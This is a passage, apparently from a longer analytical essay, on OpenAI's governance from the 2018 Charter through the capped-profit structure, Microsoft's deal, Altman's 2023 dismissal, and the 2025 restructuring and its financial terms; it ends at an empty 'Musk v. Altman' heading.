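A rival couldn't sue to enforce the promise, at least until it had signed one of the "case-by-case agreements" that the Charter mentions. In 2018, only OpenAI's own board and the attorneys general could have enforced it. The board could rewrite the Charter, and the attorneys general would have had to argue that ignoring the Charter betrayed the charity's purpose.

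The attorneys general gained more power over OpenAI in 2025, when it needed their consent to restructure. Delaware's attorney general required the new company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) is more modest, and requires the company to publish the Charter as a description of those principles. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, welcomed OpenAI's renewed promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and assist it instead. But the group pointed out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not. An attorney general could still accuse OpenAI of breaking the agreement, but would then have to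 show that a particular rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. He didn't repeat the promise to stop competing, although it was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website that June.

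## OpenAI's capped-profit company and the 2023 removal of its chief executive

On 11 March 2019, eleven months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors but remained under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI called it "capped-profit" because investors and employees could make money only up to a limit. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that money and still serve its mission.

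OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran the business as the general partner, and investors and employees shared in the profits as limited partners. Investors had no vote on management decisions (Fortune, 2025). Both groups also had to sign an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. The directors could therefore turn down profit without much fear of a lawsuit from investors.

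Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Those who did couldn't vote on payouts or any other decision where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission.

### The payout formula

Suppose an investor puts in I and would eventually earn R without a cap. The cap is a multiple, m, that OpenAI negotiated in advance with each limited partner.

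Investor's payout = the smaller of R and m × I

Nonprofit's payout from that stake = R − the investor's payout

OpenAI capped the returns of its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. In an example from TechCrunch, someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake would have earned $3 billion without the cap, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If it earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

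When the cap starts to limit an investor's return depends on the company's value when the investor bought in, not on the size of the investment. If the company was worth $3 billion at that point, for example, the stake reaches 100 times its cost when the company is worth $300 billion, or $600 billion if later share issues have halved the investor's percentage. In November 2023 OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $90 billion, so on these numbers a first-round stake was worth at most 30 times its cost. By October 2025, when OpenAI's restructuring removed the caps, the company was worth $500 billion, and the cap may have been close to limiting returns.

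Investors would have noticed the cap before the company was worth $300 billion, because they care about what it might be worth later as well as what it is worth today. Suppose the company has a one in four chance of paying out $600 billion and will otherwise pay nothing, so that it is worth $150 billion on average. The $10 million stake, undiluted, is one three-hundredth of the company. In the good case it would earn $2 billion without the cap but only $1 billion with it, so the cap reduces its average value from $500 million to $250 million. Investors therefore stood to gain more from removing the cap as OpenAI's prospects improved.

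The cap was meant to limit the concentration of wealth in extreme outcomes. An investor could still turn $10 million into $1 billion, but if AGI had come to account for a large part of the world economy, most of the money would have gone to a charity. Unlike a windfall clause, which depends on a company's profits relative to world output, the cap depended on how much each investor had put in.

The cap limited what OpenAI could pay its investors and staff, but it did nothing to limit power. OpenAI could still earn any amount, and the cap didn't affect who could decide what its systems were for. Profits above the cap would have given enormous sums to a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. Those directors couldn't legally keep the money, but they would have had a lot of say over where it went. The cap also didn't apply to profits that other companies made by using OpenAI's technology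 in their own businesses.

### Microsoft's investments

Microsoft was the most important company in that position. It invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In return for the first billion, it got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing. The technology news site GeekWire reconstructed much of the relationship from more than 200 documents in Musk's lawsuit, many of which his lawyers had selected to support his case.

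Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also pointed out that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling cloud computing than from any capped return.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it could veto major decisions. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, mergers and dissolution were among the "Major Decisions" that needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. If that was its first $1 billion, everyone else had put in only about $180 million. Microsoft wasn't part of the first round, Fortune (2019) reported. The limit on returns of 100 times the investment therefore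 applied to a small part of the outside money.

Microsoft also had influence because OpenAI would soon need more money. In 2019 OpenAI said it would focus exclusively on new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft that he preferred "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". By 2022, according to notes the executive Mira Murati made at the time, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's next investment depended on it.

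Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that by early 2023 Microsoft was planning for a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. That is about seven times its money, so OpenAI had kept its promise of lower multiples for later investors. But the target was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would roughly double in four years and reach about $570 billion in ten, before adjusting for inflation, so it would restrain only investors who were paid early.

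David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, calculated that OpenAI would have to pay out $275 billion before everyone had received their target, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). The nonprofit's target was only $6.08 billion of that, though the nonprofit would get everything paid out afterwards. The table shows what the nonprofit would have received from different total payouts, first at Schizer's figures and then if every investor's target had risen by 20% four times while the nonprofit's stayed the same.

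| Total paid out | To the nonprofit, original targets | To the nonprofit, after four rises |
|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion at most |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $6 billion at most |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $442 billion |

Even if OpenAI became one of the world's most profitable companies, investors would receive nearly all the profit. The nonprofit would receive most of the profit only if OpenAI became as successful as its founders had hoped and feared. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied at the trial that Microsoft's return could just as easily have been zero, which was true in 2019 but less so by 2023.

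### Who would decide that AGI had arrived

The founders worried about more than money, so OpenAI also excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. VentureBeat reported in November 2023, citing OpenAI's description of its structure, that the licence covered "pre-AGI technology" and that the nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI. OpenAI defined AGI there much as it had in the Charter. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, maintained that the 2023 agreement had given Microsoft access to AGI too, which is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI told the public later that year.

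On paper, this was a powerful safeguard. Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, had agreed in advance that a few directors with no duty to its shareholders could stop it from using what might be the most valuable technology ever made.

The directors would have found the power to declare AGI difficult to use. Declaring it would have cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor and the supplier of its computers, when OpenAI most needed computing power. Microsoft would have had a strong reason to argue that the system didn't qualify, and it was unclear whether "most economically valuable work" included jobs such as plumbing. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that he saw no legal obstacle to letting a board decide, but that the arrangement could lead to a "big dispute". Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*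 later relayed a report that the contract measured AGI by profits. If so, a system that outperformed people at most jobs could have stayed within Microsoft's licence until it had earned enough profit.

The exclusion also took effect only at AGI, which was too late to prevent some kinds of domination. Microsoft could have freely used a system slightly short of AGI, and such a system might already have let its owner beat every competitor. The board never declared that OpenAI had reached AGI under these terms, and in 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would have to make that decision.

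### The board and the dismissal

The board had eight members in March 2019 and six by November 2023. Three of the six were executives: Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired the board. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis had left. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner couldn't remove Altman without an executive's vote.

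Sutskever gave them that vote. He testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he had written a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

On the evening of Thursday 16 November the four directors told Murati, by then the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive the next day. At noon on Friday they dismissed Altman on a call. Murati had warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job, and that they no longer had confidence in him. Brockman lost his board seat but was supposed to stay at the company.

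The directors' plan started to fail within hours. Brockman and OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned that night. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for "responsible artificial intelligence"), that could hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft put the cost at about $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and the OpenAI shares they were still waiting to receive. On Sunday OpenAI's board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became the company's third chief executive in three days. That night Nadella publicly offered jobs to Altman and key members of his team. He also wrote, in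 *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), that Microsoft remained "committed to our partnership" with OpenAI.

Employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman, and later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. The remaining directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing. But Microsoft had approval rights over mergers, so it could probably have blocked this one.

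On Tuesday 21 November Altman and Microsoft's executives exchanged text messages about who should join the board that would oversee him. The trial later revealed the names, which GeekWire reported. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Altman eventually proposed a board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Late that night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive with this board.

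Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the directors could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing board had appointed the new one. Both statements are accurate, but while the directors were choosing their replacements, Altman was consulting Microsoft, which had offered to hire OpenAI's staff.

### What the directors had against Altman

The directors' public statement gave no examples, and for a long time neither the staff nor the public could judge whether the board had good reasons. At the trial, Toner said there had been no single cause and described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described repeated crises and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Local News Matters reported. Toner and McCauley had both learned about ChatGPT's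 launch from social media. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he probably hadn't sent an email about the release.

Murati, who became chief technology officer again when Altman returned, testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever's evidence is also hard to dismiss, because he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI stock and had no financial reason to damage its chief executive. Altman denied the accusation, and the jury did not have to decide who was right. He told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

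The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm found that the board's statement had accurately described its reasons, that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and that the dismissal didn't come from worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had the discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

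Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review, owed their board seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI released only the summary. These are reasons for caution about the conclusions that suited the two men. The finding that the old board had stated its reasons honestly is more credible because it did not suit them.

The dismissal had some connection to the danger of AI, although some people took the review to mean that it had none. The directors hadn't found a dangerous model, but a board of outsiders would learn about one mainly from the chief executive. Molo claimed, for example, that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer testified that if this was true, a board couldn't accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. McCauley thought the nonprofit's structure would work only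 if the leadership kept the board informed, and she expected the stakes to get much higher.

### The right to dismiss and the power to make it last

Nobody seriously disputes that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman. Schizer, who was paid by Musk's side, said a nonprofit's board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, and WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board paid, found that the old board had acted within its discretion. Investors had no vote to stop the dismissal, and no court reversed it. The 2019 structure worked in that narrow sense, since a board whose outside directors had no shares in the company removed the most powerful person in it.

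Altman's removal could last only if OpenAI could carry on without him. OpenAI needed its researchers, but they could leave for Microsoft, which could give them computers, salaries and a licence to the technology they had been working on. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us", because it made the employees' threat to leave much more believable and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

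The staff's threat to leave was especially effective against directors who cared about the mission. If the directors had held out and the staff had left, the people most likely to build AGI would have been working for a listed company with no cap on its profits and no nonprofit controlling it.

In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever rejected Musk's claim that their greatest power was their ability to leave. In 2023 the staff's ability to leave decided the dispute over the chief executive's removal, and Brockman was among the first to quit.

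The other explanation is that the structure was sound and the board used it badly. Sutskever said that his fellow directors had rushed, lacked experience and taken poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and said he never got a clear answer about what Altman had done. The directors gave Murati less than a day to prepare, although she had shared many of their complaints and might have persuaded the staff. They had a 52-page document but gave the public only a single phrase about candour. According to WilmerHale, they didn't expect the dismissal to destabilise the company.

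These were serious mistakes, and a board that explained itself and had a successor ready might have kept more of the staff. But some were hard to avoid. A full inquiry would have meant questioning executives who reported to Altman, and he would probably have heard about it and started gathering support. More notice would have given Microsoft more time to object. The outside directors were part-time and faced a popular chief executive, and any board of this kind would be in a similar position.

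The board also removed Altman at a bad time, when OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing shares at a valuation of up to $90 billion. People who hoped to sell could expect to lose a lot if the company collapsed. The staff may not have acted for money, since many of them admired Altman and the board had given them little reason to side with it. But the shares they held under the capped-profit structure, which were meant to help OpenAI compete for talent, gave them a reason to oppose a board that put the mission ahead of the company's value. They had signed an agreement accepting that the board could put the mission first, but nothing in it prevented them from resigning.

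One can also see the revolt as a healthy check. Four people, answerable only to a distant attorney general, tried to change the leadership of what might become the most powerful company in the world, and the staff refused to go along. Such refusals have long made it hard for small groups to seize power. This one helped the chief executive, but future employees could also refuse to go along with a chief executive. The check would lose its force if AI could do the researchers' jobs, because neither a board nor a chief executive would then need to worry much about resignations.

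The board lost so quickly because of these mistakes, and it had no good way to recover because it depended on one company for money and computers and on staff who could easily work elsewhere. A nonprofit that wanted to be able to dismiss its chief executive would have needed a second supplier of computing, enough cash to survive a few bad months, and senior managers who knew the directors well enough to trust them.

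Altman and Taylor announced on 29 November 2023 that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board, so that it would have more than 15 minutes' notice of a decision like Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the new board brought Altman back as a director, added three outsiders, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline could help directors find out sooner if a chief executive was misleading them, but it wouldn't help them keep the company running after they dismissed him.

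## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the Musk trial

On 27 December 2024, thirteen months after Altman returned as chief executive, OpenAI proposed to end the arrangement that had let a nonprofit's board dismiss him. It wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (OpenAI 2024). The nonprofit would receive shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The plan would have made the nonprofit one of the richest charities in history, but given it no more say over AGI than any other minority shareholder.

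### What the investors wanted

OpenAI said it was restructuring to raise more money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but by 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that its structure didn't allow the board to consider investors' interests directly, a restriction it had presented as a safeguard in 2019.

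According to an article in The Conversation by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a company with no cap on shareholders' profits. OpenAI was worth $157 billion at the time and might have survived the debt, but it planned to raise far more and couldn't easily risk disappointing investors. When the directors considered whether a conversion would serve the mission, they knew that refusing would be expensive.

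Investors had also reportedly balked at the nonprofit's control since Altman's dismissal in 2023, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The December plan would have satisfied them on both points by removing the cap and ending the nonprofit's control. These changes would have moved both money and power from a charity to investors.

### The objections

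Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would let the company become a "normal company", even though its ordinary decisions about prices and safety measures mattered to the mission.

Meta urged California's attorney general to block the conversion, and Musk was already suing, according to The News International's *OpenAI announces restructuring plan to create public benefit corporation*. Both had competing AI businesses, which made their objections easy to dismiss, though not wrong for that reason.

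Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) was harder to dismiss. A group of lawyers, nonprofit representatives, AI experts and former OpenAI employees sent it to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that April. More than 30 people signed it, including nine former employees, according to Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025). Page Hedley, an organiser who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, said in the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* that he was worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created".

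The letter starts from OpenAI's legal purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way to do that. The attorneys general could enforce this purpose as long as the nonprofit ran the business, but if an independent PBC ran it, only shareholders could sue, and they would mostly want more profit. The signatories concluded that no payment could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because nothing it could buy would advance its purpose as much as controlling a leading AI company.

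The signatories also used Altman's earlier statements to argue against his plan. In 2020 he had said that a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anyone starting from Earth could ever reach, and that it would not be okay for one group of investors to have that. In May 2023 he told Congress that nonprofit control, the profit caps and reserving AGI for the nonprofit kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The signatories asked why the same safeguards had become obstacles by 2024.

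OpenAI's best reply is that if nonprofit control deterred investors, keeping it might leave the nonprofit in charge of a company that had fallen behind and no longer influenced how anyone built AGI. The events of 2023 also suggest that the nonprofit had less control in practice than on paper. The strength of OpenAI's reply depends on how much money the company would have lost by keeping nonprofit control.

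### The reversal

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said OpenAI had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The company would still become a public benefit corporation and remove its profit caps.

Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is a weak reason for removing them. If competition kept OpenAI's profits modest, few investors would ever reach their caps. The caps would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, and then the founders' original concern would still apply. Simplicity was a better argument, since it would be difficult to sell stock to the public when each investor's shares had a different limit.

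He also wrote that many people around OpenAI in its early days had thought only a few trusted people should have AI, but that OpenAI now wanted to give everyone the tools. His account of the early days fits his private plan of June 2015, in which five technology entrepreneurs would decide how to use the technology. It fits less well with the public announcement that December, which already called for spreading AI widely.

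A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that "control" might mean much less in a PBC than it had in the capped-profit company. A PBC's controlling shareholder normally only elects the directors, who must then balance profit against the mission. If the nonprofit replaced directors for favouring profit, the new ones would have the same legal duty and might make the same decision. The group therefore asked the attorneys general to have the mission's priority written into the new company's certificate of incorporation.

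OpenAI was also arguing with a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations that had petitioned California in April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Its lawyers replied on 15 May with a letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". The lawyers also conceded that nonprofit oversight had deterred investors, according to a summary of *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*.

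### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had reviewed the plans for more than a year with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he would "not be in court opposing" the deal. Both had first secured commitments from OpenAI.

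When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds OpenAI's Class N shares, which carry special rights regardless of how many ordinary shares it owns, so The Conversation was wrong to conclude that the nonprofit had given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

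The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the Foundation's rights over OpenAI. As long as the Foundation holds the company's Class N shares, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, or, with an exception for acquisitions, create other shares that vote on directors.

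Other shareholders' one way to push back is to vote directors out. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At closing, employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47%, too little to reach two-thirds. With Microsoft they had 74%, so if the Foundation voted against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have had to vote for it. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Reaching two-thirds without the Foundation will become easier if OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

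The table compares the result with what came before, drawing mainly on Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the company | The nonprofit | The PBC's own board | The PBC's own board, which the Foundation appoints |
| Mission or profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission only on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
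| The nonprofit's money | All profit above the caps | Shares, reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special rights | No special rights |
| What attorneys general can police | The nonprofit's management of the whole business | The nonprofit's charitable work | The Foundation's use of its rights, and OpenAI's commitments to the two states |

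The Foundation's rights over the company are useful only if its directors are willing to act against the company, and seven of the eight, including Altman, also sat on the company's board at closing. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. A second director had to leave the company's board within a year. California also requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training, which the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers will provide.

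A director who sits on both boards might appoint himself to the company's board and then weigh shareholders' profits there. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". That argument has some merit, since a Foundation board that learned about the company only from its chief executive would have the same trouble as the board of 2023. But if the directors come to feel loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's right to dismiss them does little to constrain them. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI's Class N shares would then mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered special voting rights in February 2025 to fend off a takeover by Musk.

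Kolter's committee has the strongest powers over accidents. It can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must sign a contract giving the committee the right to approve the company's safety practices. On "safety and security issues", the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This requirement answers part of Not For Private Gain's objection from May. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same commitments.

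It isn't clear how far this power goes, because OpenAI hasn't published the September 2024 document that describes the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain also expressed doubt that part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees unless they had full-time staff and outside experts.

The new terms deal with domination much less directly. Safety and security issues plainly include a model escaping its operators or helping someone make a weapon, but they may not include a model that works perfectly and makes one customer, or OpenAI itself, too powerful. If the directors treat such a case as an ordinary business decision, they can weigh shareholders' profits against the mission. Not For Private Gain noted that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying either, an obvious way for a rich company to gain political power.

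The attorneys general can go to court if the Foundation neglects its duties or OpenAI breaks the agreements. California must get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a serious reduction in the rights of OpenAI's Class N shares, and it can charge the Foundation for expert advice. The notice requirement does not give California a veto. If the Foundation's directors chose to give up the Class N shares, an attorney general who objected would have three weeks to find a legal reason to stop them.

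### What happened to the profits above the cap

thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, compared the deal to talking a mugger who wants all your money into taking half. The blogger argued that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits and had kept only about a quarter of the company. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented the same stake as the making of one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. Which description is more accurate depends mainly on how successful OpenAI becomes.

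Let V be the total amount that OpenAI eventually pays out, and C the most that investors and employees could have received under their caps. Ignoring the nonprofit's own small claim below the caps, the comparison is:

Old terms: the nonprofit receives V − C, or nothing if V is less than C

New terms: the Foundation receives 0.26 × V

The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, which gives V = C / 0.74, or about 1.35 times C. The nonprofit does better under the new terms if V is below that point and under the old terms if V is above it.

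OpenAI has never published C, the total of the investors' targets. Schizer, in an estimate for Musk's side, put it at about $269 billion, excluding the nonprofit's own $6 billion. That makes the break-even point about $364 billion. If every investor's target had risen by 20% four times, the break-even point would be about $754 billion.

| Total paid out | Old terms, original targets | Old terms, after four rises | New terms |
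|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $6 billion at most | $6 billion at most | $52 billion |
| $364 billion | $95 billion | $6 billion at most | $95 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $442 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,731 billion | $4,442 billion | $1,300 billion |

The new terms favour the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful technology company, but favour investors if it makes the extreme profits for which it created the cap. Even a small chance of such profits greatly affects the nonprofit's average payout. Suppose OpenAI has a 90% chance of paying out $300 billion in total and a 10% chance of paying out $10 trillion. With the original targets, the old terms would be worth about $1 trillion to the nonprofit on average, and the new ones about $330 billion.

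The formula leaves out the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation gets more shares the further the price exceeds that level. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so the Foundation would start to receive shares above a valuation of about $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. OpenAI calls the extra stake "significant" but hasn't said how large it could be.

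The warrant would have to be enormous to give the Foundation as much as the cap would have. In the table's last row, the nonprofit would have received about 95% of the money with the original targets, and 89% after four increases. OpenAI says the stake and warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success, but that only requires the Foundation to end up with a little more than Microsoft.

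The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed. According to OpenAI, the warrant depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so reaching the target early wouldn't earn the Foundation anything extra. But the warrant still gives the Foundation a reason to help the company grow very large.

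The formula also ignores timing. The old terms paid the nonprofit last, possibly long after AGI arrived, while the Foundation already owns valuable shares and has committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. The best argument for the new terms is that money for safety research is worth more before a dangerous system exists than after. However, new share issues will reduce the Foundation's 26%. Under the old terms, later investors might have had caps too, which would have raised C. Removing the caps may also have increased V, if it persuaded people to invest more.

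Two months after the restructuring, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment. The Foundation could still appoint every director, but the caps on investors' returns had gone. This suggests that the December 2024 plan was wrong to assume OpenAI had to end nonprofit control to attract that much money. Investors may have cared more about the caps, or they may have expected the Foundation's board not to interfere because it shared so many members with the company's.

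The Conversation cited a more generous precedent, which shows that a state can demand majority ownership for a charity. When Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation. OpenAI's nonprofit had less to keep, though, because it had already promised investors the first share of profits.

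### Microsoft's new terms

Microsoft's licence had excluded AGI, which left open the possibility that OpenAI would never sell it. The restructuring ended that exclusion. Not For Private Gain called this change "a poignant loss", though it accepted that the exclusion would have been hard to combine with a stock listing.

In April 2026 the two companies removed the rest of the AGI clause and loosened their partnership. They renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products on Amazon's cloud and Microsoft thought this might break their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The main terms are now these:

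- OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company, though they must appear first on Microsoft's.
- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but no longer an exclusive one.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to a limit that neither company has disclosed.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns by selling OpenAI's models.

OpenAI will also stop giving Microsoft its most advanced research, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. (In July Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, described another revision, but giving up exclusive access was already part of the April deal.)

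*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying that the company gave up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the AGI clause. So Microsoft took the clause seriously enough to give up exclusivity to remove it. For OpenAI, the clause turned out to be most useful in bargaining. In exchange for dropping it, OpenAI became less dependent on one supplier, a dependence that was one reason the board lost in 2023. A future board would be better able to survive a dispute with Microsoft, but it would no longer have a contractual right to keep AGI from the company.

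### The word "safely"

In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, the mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". An article in The Conversation interpreted the change as a sign that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety.

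This is probably less bad than the timing makes it look. OpenAI had published the shorter sentence in its Charter in 2018, and it said in December 2024 that it had rephrased its mission in 2019. The tax form had been out of date for years, and OpenAI may only have wanted its documents to match.

The attorneys general required the company's directors to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security, but the mission doesn't mention either. A court could still read safety into it, since an AGI that caused a catastrophe wouldn't benefit all of humanity. It would be harder to prove that directors had broken the rule by releasing a risky model early, because they could argue that people would benefit from having it sooner. The capped-profit company's operating agreement described the mission as ensuring that "safe" AGI is developed. Copying that word into the new certificate would have given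 the attorneys general a clearer case.

### Musk v. Altman

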